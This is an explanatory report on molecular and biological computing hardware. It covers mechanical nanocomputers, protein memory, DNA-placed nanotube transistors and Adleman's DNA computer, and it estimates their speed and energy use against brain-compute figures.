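Freitas thought mechanical nanocomputers would almost certainly be slower than electronic ones of similar size, because atomic nuclei are much heavier than electrons. He put the fastest mechanical switching at about 50 picoseconds and thought electronic devices might be 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. Drexler's choice of rods makes the machine easier to analyse, but a factory that could place atoms precisely might be more useful for making electronics than mechanical computers. Chipmakers scatter small numbers of foreign atoms, called dopants, through silicon to control how it conducts, and Freitas and Merkle say that putting each one at a chosen site would improve the chips.

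### Links and joints instead of sliding rods

*Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (Merkle, Freitas and colleagues, 2018) describes a computer that uses only stiff bars, called links, and joints that let them turn. Its logic has no sliding parts, which would lose energy to friction.

Two side bars of equal length stand on a fixed base, and a third bar joins their tops. This frame represents 0 when upright and 1 when leaning to the right. A "lock" is two such frames joined by a connecting bar. At first the connecting bar is parallel to all the side bars, so either frame can lean. Once one frame leans, the connecting bar changes its angle and jams the other, so at most one frame can be at 1.

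The other main part is a "balance", a bar that the clock pushes at its centre. The data sets a lock that holds one end still, so the push moves the other end. Merkle and colleagues showed how to combine locks and balances into a NAND gate, an adder and a memory that passes a bit along a chain. Together these are enough for a general-purpose computer. They also designed a reversible gate, so a complete machine could avoid erasing bits.

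The case for low energy use comes from a simulation of one molecular joint. Turning the joint once at 100 million cycles per second would lose about 2.4 × 10^-27 joules. A whole lock would lose about ten times as much, which is roughly a hundred-thousandth of the Landauer limit. The loss per movement is proportional to speed, so halving the speed would halve the energy each operation needs.

These figures give a rough idea of the FLOP per second that one watt could support. If a FLOP takes 10,000 lock movements, which allows for several locks in each of a few thousand gate operations, then

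1 joule ÷ (10^4 × 2.4 × 10^-26 joules) ≈ 4 × 10^21 FLOP.

One watt would therefore support about 4 × 10^21 FLOP per second, compared with about 1.7 × 10^16 operations per second for rod logic. At Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain using 20 watts would perform 5 × 10^13 FLOP per second per watt. On the same assumption, 10^15 FLOP per second would take about 10^11 locks, which would fill a cube 85 micrometres wide and use a quarter of a microwatt, so heat would almost cease to be a problem.

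But that calculation counts only friction in the joints. Merkle and colleagues say that a machine this efficient would also need reversible logic and a clock that stores and returns energy with very little loss, which they don't design in detail. The friction figure comes from a joint turning freely in its housing, and they acknowledge that attaching it to other links, or placing many joints close together, could change the drag. The estimate of 4 × 10^21 is therefore best treated as an upper limit for this design at 100 megahertz.

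Their molecular lock, which exists only as a computer model, contains 87,595 carbon atoms and 33,100 hydrogen atoms and measures about 27 by 32 by 7 nanometres. They calculated that moving it at 100 megahertz would put about 3.6 × 10^-12 newtons on its parts, less than a thousandth of the force needed to break a bond between two carbon atoms. The design should also work at larger sizes. They proposed a demonstration with 3D-printed links on pegboard, and estimated that existing methods for making tiny silicon machines could fit the equivalent of 2,200 transistors on a chip 2.8 centimetres square, about as many as Intel's first microprocessor had in 1971.

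The paper's 2019 revision states that no working system existed yet. CBN Nano Technologies received a US patent on the approach in 2020 (Merkle, Freitas and colleagues, 2020, *Mechanical computing systems*), but a patent doesn't require a working device. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Material Logic*, which covers mechanical logic more generally, identifies two remaining tasks for a full mechanical computer: combining gates into working circuits, and getting data in and out.

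### The dispute over whether anyone could build it

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, a family of carbon molecules, argued in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. He thought an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control every atom in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit around the reaction and too sticky to let go of the atoms. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between the two men.

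Drexler replied that none of his designs had such fingers. The atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so a machine needs to position only the molecule, much as an enzyme does. Smalley agreed that enzymes do precise chemistry, but said that they need water and that cells working in water cannot make silicon crystals, steel or copper. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they worked without water.

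Drexler answered that the factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together and keep apart any that should not react. For well-chosen reactions, he expected each device to perform millions of steps per second about as reliably as a digital switch. Smalley countered that many atoms move at once during a reaction, and that pushing two molecules together gives only crude control over them, so most pushes would produce the wrong reaction. He expected very few reactions to work reliably.

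Smalley's claim about water was probably too broad. The US National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) describes several experiments with scanning probes, instruments that move a very sharp tip over a surface. One group used a probe to perform every step of a simple organic reaction. Others removed chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, and in 2004 researchers used that method to put single phosphorus atoms at selected sites in a silicon crystal. None of this chemistry needed enzymes in water. In a letter that June, reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he knew of no scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water.

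The point about a short list of reactions is harder to answer, because only experiments can show how long the list is. But the limit matters less for a computer than for a machine meant to build almost anything. The molecular lock contains only carbon and hydrogen, so a few reliable reactions might be enough to make it.

The physicist Richard Jones, author of *Soft Machines*, raised different problems. At the nanometre scale, heat constantly shakes every part and surfaces stick strongly to each other. The machines in cells are soft and make use of both effects, and Jones thought engineers would do better to learn from them than to shrink rigid machinery. Drexler had partly anticipated this in 1981. He argued that a machine's absence from nature doesn't show that it is impossible, any more than it does for technology based on the wheel, because evolution can reach only what it can build up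 in small steps.

Part of Jones's objection can be checked with a calculation. A part held in place with stiffness s typically shakes by about √(kT/s). Merkle and colleagues calculated a sideways stiffness of 13 newtons per metre for one joint, which gives

√(4.1 × 10^-21 ÷ 13) ≈ 1.8 × 10^-11 metres, or 0.018 nanometres.

Neighbouring atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart, so a single joint seems steady enough. A long row of slightly flexible links would shake more, and the calculation doesn't cover surfaces that stick together or rearrange their atoms.

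The National Research Council focused on manufacturing errors. When parts assemble themselves, nothing corrects mistakes, and every extra part adds another chance of error. Beyond some level of complexity, almost no finished product works. Cells and factories avoid this by checking and sorting parts along the way, and a molecular factory would have to do the same.

The benchmark computer has a mass of about 10^-16 kilograms, equivalent to about 5 × 10^9 carbon atoms. If a machine added one atom at a time and made one error in a million, each unit would contain about 5,000 misplaced atoms. At one error in 10^11, the rate Drexler cites for DNA copying in some cells, about 95% of units would have no errors. Some errors would be harmless and spare gates could make up for others, but an assembler would still need accuracy closer to that of a cell than to that of an early laboratory experiment.

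Assembly speed is also a problem. At a million atoms per second, one tool would take about 83 minutes to build a unit and 160 years to build the million units needed for 10^15 operations per second. A million tools could finish in 83 minutes, but they would have to be made first, which is why Drexler wanted factories that could build more factories.

The National Research Council acknowledged that Drexler and others had published technical arguments that molecular manufacturing systems could reach the necessary speed, accuracy and efficiency. But it concluded that the reliability of such systems was very hard to predict, and that there seemed to be no experiments to support the predictions. Foresight Institute's *National academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* quotes this conclusion and welcomes the call for experiments. Both responses seem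 reasonable, because neither Drexler nor his critics had shown whether molecular manufacturing could work.

### Progress by 2026

Protein design has gone much further than the rest of the plan. David Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the other half for an AI system that predicts how proteins fold. In 2022 Baker's group reported designed proteins that assemble into an axle with a rotor around it. The rotor was designed to sit at several angles, and it does, but the device has no motor to turn it in a chosen direction. Drexler described machine parts of this kind in 1981, but the device is still far from an arm that can hold two molecules and make them react.

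Self-assembly can also produce structures large enough for some of the parts. *Nano-solutions for the 21st century* (Drexler and Pamlin, 2013) shows an atomically precise structure of about half a million atoms, made quickly and cheaply from biological molecules. It has four times as many atoms as the molecular lock, but only a ten-thousandth as many as the benchmark computer. Biological molecules are also much softer than diamond. Chemists have made some progress towards stiffer materials, including chains of modified amino acids with two links between neighbouring units. The National Research Council thought the rigid shapes of these chains might make them useful for building precise three-dimensional objects.

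Work on placing atoms one by one has remained largely separate from protein design. Researchers made simple mechanical devices this way decades ago. Freitas describes a 1996 IBM experiment in which a probe slid carbon molecules along steps on a copper surface, like beads on an abacus. That same year, another group built and operated a reversible mechanical latch about 50 nanometres across. In both experiments, a much larger instrument moved the parts.

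The National Research Council extrapolated in 2006 that if the smallest features in mass-produced chips halved every five years, chipmakers would reach atomic dimensions around 2046. It warned that ordinary silicon transistors would stop working before then. Chipmakers would therefore need new devices as well as finer tools.

Researchers had still not settled on how to build a molecular factory in September 2023, when participants at a San Francisco workshop compared possible designs. Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023) includes a "molecular printer" that would place molecular blocks one at a time, and a variant that would switch on selected reaction sites across a surface. These were still proposals for research, 42 years after Drexler's paper. As of 2026, nobody appears to have built a molecular lock or a rod-logic gate, and the benchmark computer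 would need a million gates working together.

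## Proteins and DNA as parts of electronic and optical chips

While Drexler's plan depended on a factory that nobody knew how to build, other researchers wanted to put proteins and DNA into chips much like existing ones. In the early 1980s people called these devices "biochips", though the designs had little in common with each other.

Forrest Carter, a chemist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, wanted to shrink the electronic switch to a single molecule. He hoped to fit as many as 10^18 switches into a cubic centimetre, or one in every cube 10 nanometres wide. This was a thousand times the density in Drexler's cautious 1981 estimate. James McAlear and John Wehrung, who ran a small company in Maryland, stayed closer to existing chips. They patented the use of a protein film as the layer in which a manufacturer draws a circuit's pattern, and hoped that proteins would eventually assemble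 much denser circuits by themselves.

Michael Conrad of Wayne State University wanted to compute without ordinary logic gates. An enzyme recognises its target by shape, and he thought one such match could replace many digital steps. Nobody could program this kind of machine line by line, so engineers would have to vary its proteins and keep the versions that worked. In 2001 Conrad and Klaus-Peter Zauner got an enzyme to compute exclusive-or, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Slow chemistry is a serious problem for this approach. If an enzyme took a millisecond to do the work of 1,000 gates, it would match only a million gate operations per second, while a single silicon gate can perform a billion.

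None of these proposals led to a working computer. In *Protein-Based Computers*, Birge (1995) reported that no computer component containing protein was on the market and that nobody was seriously proposing a purely biomolecular computer. He expected hybrids of protein and silicon instead, one-fiftieth the size of the computers of the time and up to 100 times as fast. He wrote that a protein computer could in theory be 1,000 times faster.

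His argument was mostly about size. A transistor in 1995 was about a micrometre across, roughly a thousand times the size of a protein molecule, and smaller switches usually work faster. He also expected proteins to be cheaper, because chips became five times as expensive to manufacture each time their parts were halved in size.

### A memory made from a bacterial protein

Birge, a chemist at Syracuse University, worked mainly with bacteriorhodopsin, a purple protein from bacteria that live in salt marshes. When light hits the protein, it changes shape and moves a proton across the cell's membrane, which supplies the cell with energy. The shapes absorb different colours, so a laser can detect which shape a molecule is in. The protein tolerates heat and strong light and can go through hundreds of millions of cycles before it breaks down, according to the National Research Council's *Opportunities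 in Biotechnology for Future Army Applications* (2001).

Soviet scientists were the first to try to compute with bacteriorhodopsin. They made microfiche film from the protein and reportedly built a processor for military radar, although the details were still secret when Birge wrote.

The memory relies on two paths the molecule can take. Green light sends the molecule from its resting state, bR, through the states K, M and O and then back to bR. If red light hits the molecule while it is in O, it switches to state P and soon relaxes into state Q. Q can last for several years, but blue light returns the molecule to bR. In Birge's design, bR stands for 0, and P and Q both stand for 1.

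Lasers write data into a cube of the protein as follows:

1. Green lasers light one thin slice of the cube, called a page, and start the cycle there.
2. A few milliseconds later, when the number of molecules in O is near its peak, red lasers at right angles to the green ones light only the spots that should hold a 1.
3. The molecules at those spots change to P and then Q. The rest of the page returns to bR, so those spots hold 0.

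The red beams cross the whole cube, but they leave the other pages unchanged because the molecules there are not in O. When a page is read, the green lasers start the cycle again, and two milliseconds later the red lasers fire at very low power. Molecules that began in bR are now in O and absorb the red light, while molecules in P or Q let it through. A detector on the far side therefore registers dark spots for 0 and bright spots for 1.

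Birge calculated that a page of 1,024 by 1,024 bits would take about 10 milliseconds to write, or about 10 million characters per second. Eight cubes working together would write 80 million characters per second. He put the theoretical density at 10^12 bits per cubic centimetre, and said most investigators expected about 300 times the capacity of flat optical disks in practice.

That density is only one bit per cubic micrometre. Millions of protein molecules could fit in that space, but visible light cannot be focused tightly enough to pick out one of them. The molecule's small size, which was the main reason to expect a denser computer, is therefore of little use in an optical memory. The rod memory Freitas described would hold ten million times as much in the same volume, but it too exists only on paper.

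The speed claims have a similar problem. The change from bR to K takes a few trillionths of a second, about a thousandth of the time an ordinary semiconductor switch took in 1995. But early devices that used this change worked only at liquid nitrogen temperature. The room-temperature memory depends on O, which takes milliseconds to form, and a full cycle of writing or reading takes billions of times as long as the step from bR to K.

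By 2001, the National Research Council was describing a version that stored 7 to 10 gigabytes in a block measuring 1 by 1 by 3 centimetres, which is 2% to 3% of the theoretical density. At 10 gigabytes per block, storing the 10^14 bytes that Moravec attributes to the brain's synapses would take 10,000 blocks, totalling 30 litres without the lasers. At Birge's speed of 10 million characters per second for each block, reading everything once would take about 17 minutes, even with all the blocks working at once. It would take about 800,000 blocks to read data as fast as one B200 chip reads its memory.

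Birge also built an associative memory, which finds the stored item that best matches its input. It stored images as holograms in thin films of the protein, so that many images could share the same film. Many computer scientists thought the brain worked in a similar way and that AI would need large memories of this kind. Birge predicted that hybrid computers would be the first to combine the three things he considered crucial for AI hardware: terabytes of storage, associative memory and a high capacity for parallel processing.

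Birge was confident that hybrids of some type would be available within eight years and expected them to dominate scientific computing and multimedia within two decades, but neither happened. The products that reached the market used the protein as a light-sensitive film. The National Research Council lists devices for controlling beams of light, sold by companies in Germany, Israel and the United States, and a European machine that recognises banknotes. The US Army used the film in equipment that inspected ammunition. Birge had warned that competing designs might replace parts of his own, and electronic memory eventually provided the gigabytes of pocket-sized storage he had imagined.

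### DNA as a scaffold

DNA origami is one way to hold electronic parts in place. A long single strand of DNA folds into a shape the designer has chosen, and short strands hold the folds by each binding to two or more separate stretches of the long strand. The designer knows which sequence will end up at each point on the finished shape, and can attach a part there by coating the part with matching DNA. Features can be as small as 2 nanometres.

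Many experiments have used this method to place carbon nanotubes, carbon cylinders about a nanometre wide. Some nanotubes are semiconductors and can serve as a transistor's channel, which carries current when a voltage on a nearby electrode, the gate, switches it on. Others conduct like metals and can't be switched off. *Self-assembly of carbon nanotubes into two-dimensional geometries using DNA origami templates*, published online in 2009, describes laying pairs of nanotubes across each other on pieces of origami. One of several crossings worked stably as a transistor.

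### Dwyer's trillion processors

Before that experiment, *Self-Assembled Computer Architecture* (Dwyer, 2003) proposed a much larger design, a computer with about 10^19 parts, mostly silicon rods with DNA on their ends. Matching strands would join the rods into a framework of tiny cubes, and a metal coating on the DNA would carry current from rod to rod. Some of the rods would be transistors. Assembling the framework one face at a time would allow the same DNA sequences to be reused, so 15 would be enough for the logic circuits.

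Dwyer's main machine has 10^12 small processors. In simulations, an average operation on 16-bit whole numbers took 158 clock cycles, or about 0.4 microseconds at 400 million cycles per second. The total is

10^12 processors ÷ (3.95 × 10^-7 seconds) = 2.5 × 10^18 operations per second.

This was nearly 900 times his figure for IBM's BlueGene/L, a supercomputer then under development, for about the same electrical power. It is 25 times Bostrom's estimate for the brain, although a 16-bit operation on whole numbers is simpler than a FLOP. Dwyer's machine would use up to 3.5 megawatts and fill 12 cubic metres.

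Heat accounts for much of the volume. Dwyer calculated that the processors could fit in a cube about 15 centimetres wide, but the cube would then need more than 53 hours to cool after every 90 milliseconds of work.

The total speed is also a misleading measure of what the machine could do for AI. Dwyer thought the only advantage of self-assembly over conventional chipmaking was the number of parts it could produce. He wrote, "Every other design feature has changed dramatically for the worse." Self-assembled circuits would have to be small and tolerate many faults, and fast connections between them would be impractical. So his processors don't communicate with one another, and each has only about 10 bytes of memory.

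This works well for a task such as breaking a code by trying every key. Each processor would receive a random number during assembly and use it to choose which keys to try. An outside controller could then locate the processor that found the right key through a series of yes-or-no queries. Dwyer estimated that the machine could break the Data Encryption Standard, an older encryption method, in about 15 seconds, compared with nearly four hours for BlueGene/L.

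A neural network is a much worse fit for this machine. Ten bytes could hold five 16-bit weights, but each processor would have to send its results to many others before the next layer could begin, and it has no way to do so. With the right connections, the machine could perform 10^26 operations in about 15 months at 2.5 × 10^18 operations per second, but adding them would remove the simplification that made the design plausible.

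Dwyer thought a machine of this type might be possible within a decade, but building one was far beyond his resources. Nobody appears to have built one since. His performance figures for the whole machine are scaled up from simulations of individual transistors and circuits.

### Carbon nanotubes in DNA trenches

Experiments in 2020 dealt with a much smaller part of the problem, how to lay several nanotubes side by side in one transistor. Parallel nanotubes carry more current than a single one, but they must be close together, evenly spaced and free of crossings. On a flat piece of DNA, a nanotube can stick at one point and swivel out of line.

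In *Precise pitch-scaling of carbon nanotube arrays within three-dimensional DNA nanotrenches*, Sun, Shen and colleagues solved this by building DNA blocks with parallel trenches. Short strands stuck up from the floor of each trench, and they wrapped the nanotubes in matching strands. DNA carries a negative charge, so the trench walls repelled the wrapped nanotubes. Only a nanotube lying along the trench could bind to enough of the floor strands to overcome this repulsion. Once in place, it covered those strands and kept other nanotubes out.

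Sun and colleagues set the average spacing between nanotubes at 24.1, 16.8, 12.6 or 10.4 nanometres by changing the width of the trenches and walls. At the closest spacing, the standard deviation was 0.4 nanometres. The nanotubes lay within 2 degrees of the trench direction and correctly filled more than 95% of the inner trenches. A few millionths of a litre of solution produced millions of these arrays at once, though each held only 4 to 15 nanotubes.

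DNA's advantage was that it arranged the nanotubes in an orderly way, 10.4 nanometres apart, or about 96 per micrometre. Other methods can pack in more than 500 per micrometre, but the nanotubes often cross or clump. According to Sun and colleagues, the DNA spacing was also finer than conventional chipmaking could then achieve for the channels within a transistor.

The first transistors made this way performed poorly. Sun and colleagues had burned away the DNA, which left a residue around the nanotubes. In *DNA-directed nano-fabrication of high-performance carbon-nanotube field-effect transistors*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues instead pinned the nanotubes down with metal bars at both ends and rinsed off the DNA with water and dilute hydrogen peroxide. The nanotubes stayed aligned, and the team then added the rest of the transistor.

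To test how much the rinsing mattered, they put DNA back into the channels of some devices. The table compares the transistors that worked.

| Measure | With DNA in the channel | Without DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Working transistors | 12 of 19 | 6 of 11 |
| Current when on, per micrometre of width | 4 to 50 microamps | 25 to 154 microamps |
| Average gate voltage needed to change the current tenfold | 164 millivolts | 103 millivolts |

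A lower figure in the last row means that the transistor switches more sharply. An ordinary transistor at room temperature cannot go below about 60 millivolts, and the best single-nanotube device reached that limit. Shortening the channel from 200 to 100 nanometres raised the current to 300 microamps per micrometre but made switching less sharp. Transistors with more than twice as many conventionally grown nanotubes per micrometre carried a similar current.

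Zhao and colleagues also tried to line up the DNA blocks across a larger surface. They cut long, narrow cavities into a plastic coating on a silicon wafer and let the blocks settle into them. Over an area of 0.35 square centimetres, blocks occupied more than 85% of the cavities the researchers counted. Of these blocks, 56% lay within 1 degree of the intended direction and 90% within 7 degrees.

These results come from different samples. The transistor that carried 154 microamps had nanotubes 24 nanometres apart, and the large-area test used pairs of nanotubes 16 nanometres apart. Neither used the closest spacing of 10.4 nanometres. A later protocol, *Biotemplated precise assembly approach toward ultra-scaled high-performance electronics*, still lists disorder in the assembly and damage to the surfaces between materials as the limits on using DNA this way.

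### Protein wires that switch at the voltage of a neuron

Proteins are also used in memristors, components whose electrical resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to them. Memristors somewhat resemble synapses, which change strength with use. Most memristors need 0.2 to 2 volts to switch, while the signals in living neurons are below about 0.1 volts. *Bioinspired bio-voltage memristors* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes one that switches at 0.04 to 0.1 volts, made with protein wires from the bacterium *Geobacter sulfurreducens*.

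The device has a silver electrode on one side. A voltage strips electrons from some of the silver atoms, and the resulting ions drift to the other electrode, where they regain electrons and become metal. The silver builds up into a thread that bridges the gap and carries most of the current, so the resistance drops. When the voltage falls close to zero, the thread breaks up by itself. The bacterium naturally uses its protein wires to pass electrons to metals. *Memristors with Biomaterials for Biorealistic Neuromorphic Applications*, a 2022 review, explains that this ability helps the silver ions regain electrons, so a lower voltage is enough.

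A 2021 follow-up, *Self-sustained green neuromorphic interfaces*, reports an average switching voltage of 65 millivolts across 117 devices, with a standard deviation of 14 millivolts. The current could be as low as 0.1 to 10 billionths of an amp, so a device would use between 6.5 × 10^-12 and 6.5 × 10^-10 watts while switching. If each switching took a millisecond, which is an assumption, 10^15 of them per second would use between 6.5 and 650 watts. The brain's 20 watts falls within that range, but the estimate leaves out all the surrounding circuits.

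The devices survived 10,000 switching cycles in tests, which is less than three hours of use at one cycle per second. They may last much longer, but a year of use at that rate would take more than 30 million cycles.

In 2025 UMass Amherst announced an artificial neuron made with the same protein wires. Jun Yao, one of the engineers, told ScienceAlert that earlier artificial neurons used 10 times the voltage and 100 times the power. The lower voltage may explain the entire drop in power, because power rises with the square of the voltage when resistance stays the same.

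Matching a neuron's voltage is most useful for connecting electronics to living cells, which the university presents as one of the main applications, and matters less for building a fast computer. An artificial neuron that copies the timing of a real one takes about a millisecond per signal, so it lacks the speed that is the main advantage of electronics. The brain works at that pace, but to match it researchers would have to show that they can make and wire the devices in very large numbers.

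### From single devices to a chip

The DNA-placed nanotube transistor is probably the most promising of these devices for computing. The DNA is gone before the transistor operates, so it doesn't slow the device down. If each gate contained four transistors and worked once per nanosecond, a chip would need 400 million to 4 billion transistors to perform the 10^17 to 10^18 gate operations per second required for Carlsmith's central guess.

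The 2020 experiments were a long way from that. Only 6 of 11 transistors worked, and at that rate a circuit of 20 would have about a 1 in 200,000 chance of having no failures. All five failures involved metallic nanotubes, which DNA had positioned along with the semiconducting ones, so better placement would not fix this. To avoid such failures entirely, a chip with a billion transistors and six nanotubes in each would need fewer than one metallic nanotube in 6 billion, unless it had spare parts or some way of removing the metallic ones. The working transistors were also all p-channel, while most modern logic pairs p-channel transistors with n-channel ones.

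Wiring would still depend largely on conventional chipmaking. In Zhao and colleagues' transistors, DNA set the spacing of the nanotubes, while conventional methods added the metal contacts and the gate. Each channel was 100 or 200 nanometres long, many times the spacing between nanotubes. DNA could help a chipmaker fit more current into a narrow transistor, but it would not by itself provide the billions of connections between transistors.

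Dwyer's design avoids much of this difficulty by using small, separate processors, so a fault in one leaves the rest working. For AI, however, the processors would need to exchange results constantly, so a single broken connection could affect many of them. A self-assembled AI chip would probably need spare connections and a way to test itself and route signals around its faults.

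## DNA molecules that search for answers in a test tube

In 1994, Leonard Adleman, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, used DNA to compute, whereas in the nanotube transistors the DNA was gone before any computing began. He had been learning laboratory methods for AIDS research when a textbook description of DNA polymerase reminded him of a Turing machine. No known enzyme could run an arbitrary program, so he looked for a problem he could solve with enzymes that cells already had.

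Adleman chose the Hamiltonian path problem, which is to decide whether a map of cities and one-way flights has a route that starts at one named city, ends at another, and visits every other city exactly once. Nobody knows an efficient method that works for every map, and the known methods can take time that grows exponentially with the number of cities. Adleman's map had seven cities, numbered 0 to 6, and 14 flights. In his unscientific survey, people took about 54 seconds to find the answer by eye.

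### How the experiment worked

Adleman gave each city a random sequence of 20 bases. The strand for a flight combined the second half of the departure city's sequence with the first half of the arrival city's. So the strand for the flight from city 2 to city 3 ended with the first half of city 3's sequence, and the strand for the flight from city 3 to city 4 began with the second half. He then added "splints", strands complementary to a city's full sequence. The splint for city 3 bound to both flight strands and held them end to end, and the enzyme ligase joined them permanently.

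He mixed about 3 × 10^13 copies of each flight with the splints in a tenth of a millilitre of liquid. The strands met at random and formed chains, each representing a route. Nearly all of the chains were wrong, so he filtered them in three steps:

1. He used the polymerase chain reaction, which copies a chosen stretch of DNA through repeated heating and cooling, to multiply the strands that began at city 0 and ended at city 6. These soon far outnumbered the rest.
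2. He used an electric field to pull the strands through a gel, in which short strands move faster than long ones. He kept the strands 140 bases long, which is the length of a route with seven stops.
3. He attached the complement of city 1 to tiny magnetic beads, kept the strands that stuck to them, and washed the others away. He repeated this for cities 2, 3, 4 and 5.

Any strand that passed all three filters had seven stops and included all seven cities, so it visited each city once. To read the order, Adleman copied the stretch from city 0 to each of the other cities and measured its length. The copies ending at city 1 had 40 bases, those ending at city 2 had 60, and so on up to 140 for city 6. The route was therefore 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6.

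The filtering was imperfect. After the second step, the mixture apparently still contained 120-base strands for a route that skipped city 2, though the beads later removed them. Adleman warned that errors could matter more on larger maps, because ligase might join flights that don't connect and the beads might lose a correct strand. He advised checking the final answer against the map, which is easy for this problem.

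### How many operations per second?

Adleman counted each joining of two strands as one operation. He assumed that about half of the 4 × 10^14 flight strands had joined, and estimated the total at roughly 10^14 operations.

He later wrote that the joining took about one second, and popular accounts converted this to a rate of 100 trillion FLOP per second. But he had left the mixture to react for four hours. If each ligase enzyme makes about one join per second, finishing in a second would have required 10^14 enzyme molecules. The whole computation took about seven days of laboratory work, including a full day for the magnetic beads. The calculated rate depends greatly on which of these times is used.

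| Time counted | Joins per second |
|---|---|
| One second, as Adleman later described it | 10^14 |
| Four hours, the length of the joining reaction | 7 × 10^9 |
| Seven days, the whole computation | 1.7 × 10^8 |

The last row seems the fairest, since nobody could have known the answer any earlier. Its speed is about 170 times what Adleman gave for a desktop computer in 1994, but about 6,000 times slower than the fastest supercomputers of the time. Most of the joins were also redundant. Adleman thought less than an attomole (about 600,000 molecules) of each strand would probably have been enough, but he used at least 50 million times as many.

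He considered 10^20 operations entirely plausible with larger quantities of DNA, which would mean a few grams. If the joining still took four hours, the rate would be 7 × 10^15 operations per second, consistent with his claim that the method would be more than a thousand times faster than supercomputers. Averaged over seven days, the rate would be 1.7 × 10^14 per second. That is slightly above Moravec's figure of 10^14 instructions per second for the brain, if a join could somehow do the work of a computer instruction.

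One ATP molecule supplies enough energy for one join, so a joule is enough for about 2 × 10^19 joins. Adleman estimated that the supercomputers of 1994 performed at most 10^9 operations per joule. Each join uses only about 17 times the Landauer limit.

However, the calculation leaves out the laboratory equipment. Adleman's first filter ran for 35 heating cycles of at least 75 seconds each, or about 44 minutes in total. Assuming the machine drew 500 watts, it used 1.3 million joules. At 10^14 joins, that is about 8 × 10^7 joins per joule, which is worse than the supercomputers. Adleman expected the other steps to use little energy compared with a supercomputer. That might be true at 10^20 joins, because one machine's energy would be spread over a million times as many operations.

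DNA also stores data very densely, at about one bit per cubic nanometre by Adleman's estimate. The 10^14 bytes that Moravec attributed to the brain's synapses would fit in a cube less than 0.1 millimetres wide. But Adleman's experiment needed days of filtering to find one sequence, and a neural network has to read its weights constantly.

Adleman doubted whether anyone could use so many operations productively. Electronic computers can perform many kinds of operation and apply them flexibly. They can easily multiply two 100-digit numbers, for example, which he thought would be daunting with the enzymes and methods of the time. He hoped DNA might still compete on problems that required a huge parallel search.

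### More DNA than the Earth weighs

Even for searches, the amount of DNA becomes a problem. Adding a city to the map adds only a little laboratory work, but it multiplies the number of possible routes. The test tube needs enough strands to cover nearly all of them, or it may not contain the right one. Juris Hartmanis, a computer scientist at Cornell University, objected in 1995 that solving a 200-city problem this way would take a mass of DNA greater than that of the Earth.

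A rough calculation shows why. Adleman's map had an average of two flights per city. On a 200-city map with the same average, a route of 199 flights could go about 2^199, or 8 × 10^59, different ways. At 20 bases per city, each strand would have 4,000 bases and weigh about 2.2 × 10^-21 kilograms. One strand for every route would weigh

8 × 10^59 × 2.2 × 10^-21 kilograms ≈ 1.8 × 10^39 kilograms.

The Earth weighs about 6 × 10^24 kilograms, so the DNA would weigh as much as 300 trillion Earths. Shorter sequences would hardly help, because giving 200 cities different names takes at least four bases each, which would only cut the weight to a fifth.

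Searching in parallel saves time by using more DNA, and the amount needed rises very quickly with the number of cities. On the same assumptions, a 100-city map would need about 700,000 tonnes of DNA. Adleman's projected 10^20 joins would be enough for about 61 cities, with one strand per route and no spare copies in case of errors. A thousand times as much DNA would add only about ten cities.

Hartmanis's objection applies to methods that make a strand for every possible answer. Adleman called his method naive and expected better methods to extend its range. His group later used DNA to find 20 true-or-false values that satisfied a long list of conditions. *Solution of a 20-Variable 3-SAT Problem on a DNA Computer* (2002) describes an exhaustive search of 2^20 (just over a million) possibilities and suggests that this may have been the largest problem yet solved without electronics. Earlier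 DNA computers had solved problems with up to nine variables, or 512 possibilities, according to Physics World.

That was a big improvement in the laboratory, but a million possibilities are few for a chip. If checking each one took 1,000 clock cycles, an ordinary processor running at 10^9 cycles per second could check them all in about a second. Miller likewise conceded in a news summary, *dna computer solves complex problem*, that the DNA computer could not match a modern electronic one.

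Exhaustive search would be an impractical way to train an AI. A neural network with only 67 weights, each limited to two values, would have 1.5 × 10^20 possible settings, more than the number of joins in Adleman's projected large experiment. Language models have billions of weights. Developers can train them only because they calculate which way to adjust each weight instead of trying every combination.

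### A machine that cuts up its input

Adleman had to do every step of his computation by hand. In 2001 Yaakov Benenson, Ehud Shapiro and their colleagues at the Weizmann Institute in Israel built a DNA machine that ran by itself once they had mixed the ingredients.

It was a finite automaton, one of the simplest kinds of computer. A finite automaton reads a string of symbols from left to right, storing only which of a few states it is in. Suppose it has to check whether a string contains an even number of *a*'s. It starts in state 0, which means "even so far". Each *a* switches it between state 0 and state 1, and each *b* leaves the state unchanged. For the string *abba*, it moves from 0 to 1 at the first *a*, stays there for both *b*'s, and returns to 0 at the last *a*, so the answer is yes.

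In the molecular version, the input is a piece of double-stranded DNA with one strand extending four bases beyond the other. Each symbol is five base pairs long in the 2003 design, so the four exposed bases can be either the first four of a symbol or the last four. The first four represent state 1 and the last four state 0, so the exposed end encodes both the current symbol and the current state.

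Each rule is a short piece of DNA too. One end sticks to a particular combination of symbol and state. The piece also contains a site where an enzyme called FokI binds, sometimes with a spacer between that site and the sticky end. FokI cuts at a fixed distance from its binding site, so the length of the spacer determines where it cuts the next symbol. With no spacer, the machine moves from state 1 to state 0. A spacer of one base pair keeps the state the same, and a spacer of two base pairs moves it from 0 to 1.

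The cut removes the symbol the machine has read and exposes part of the next one, which another rule can recognise. This continues until the string ends. The leftover piece is one base longer for state 1 than for state 0, and researchers can measure the difference on a gel.

With two states and two symbols there are eight possible rules, and 255 ways to choose one or more of them. There are three ways to choose which final states count as "yes", so the machine can run 765 programs. Programming it means choosing which rule molecules to add to the tube.

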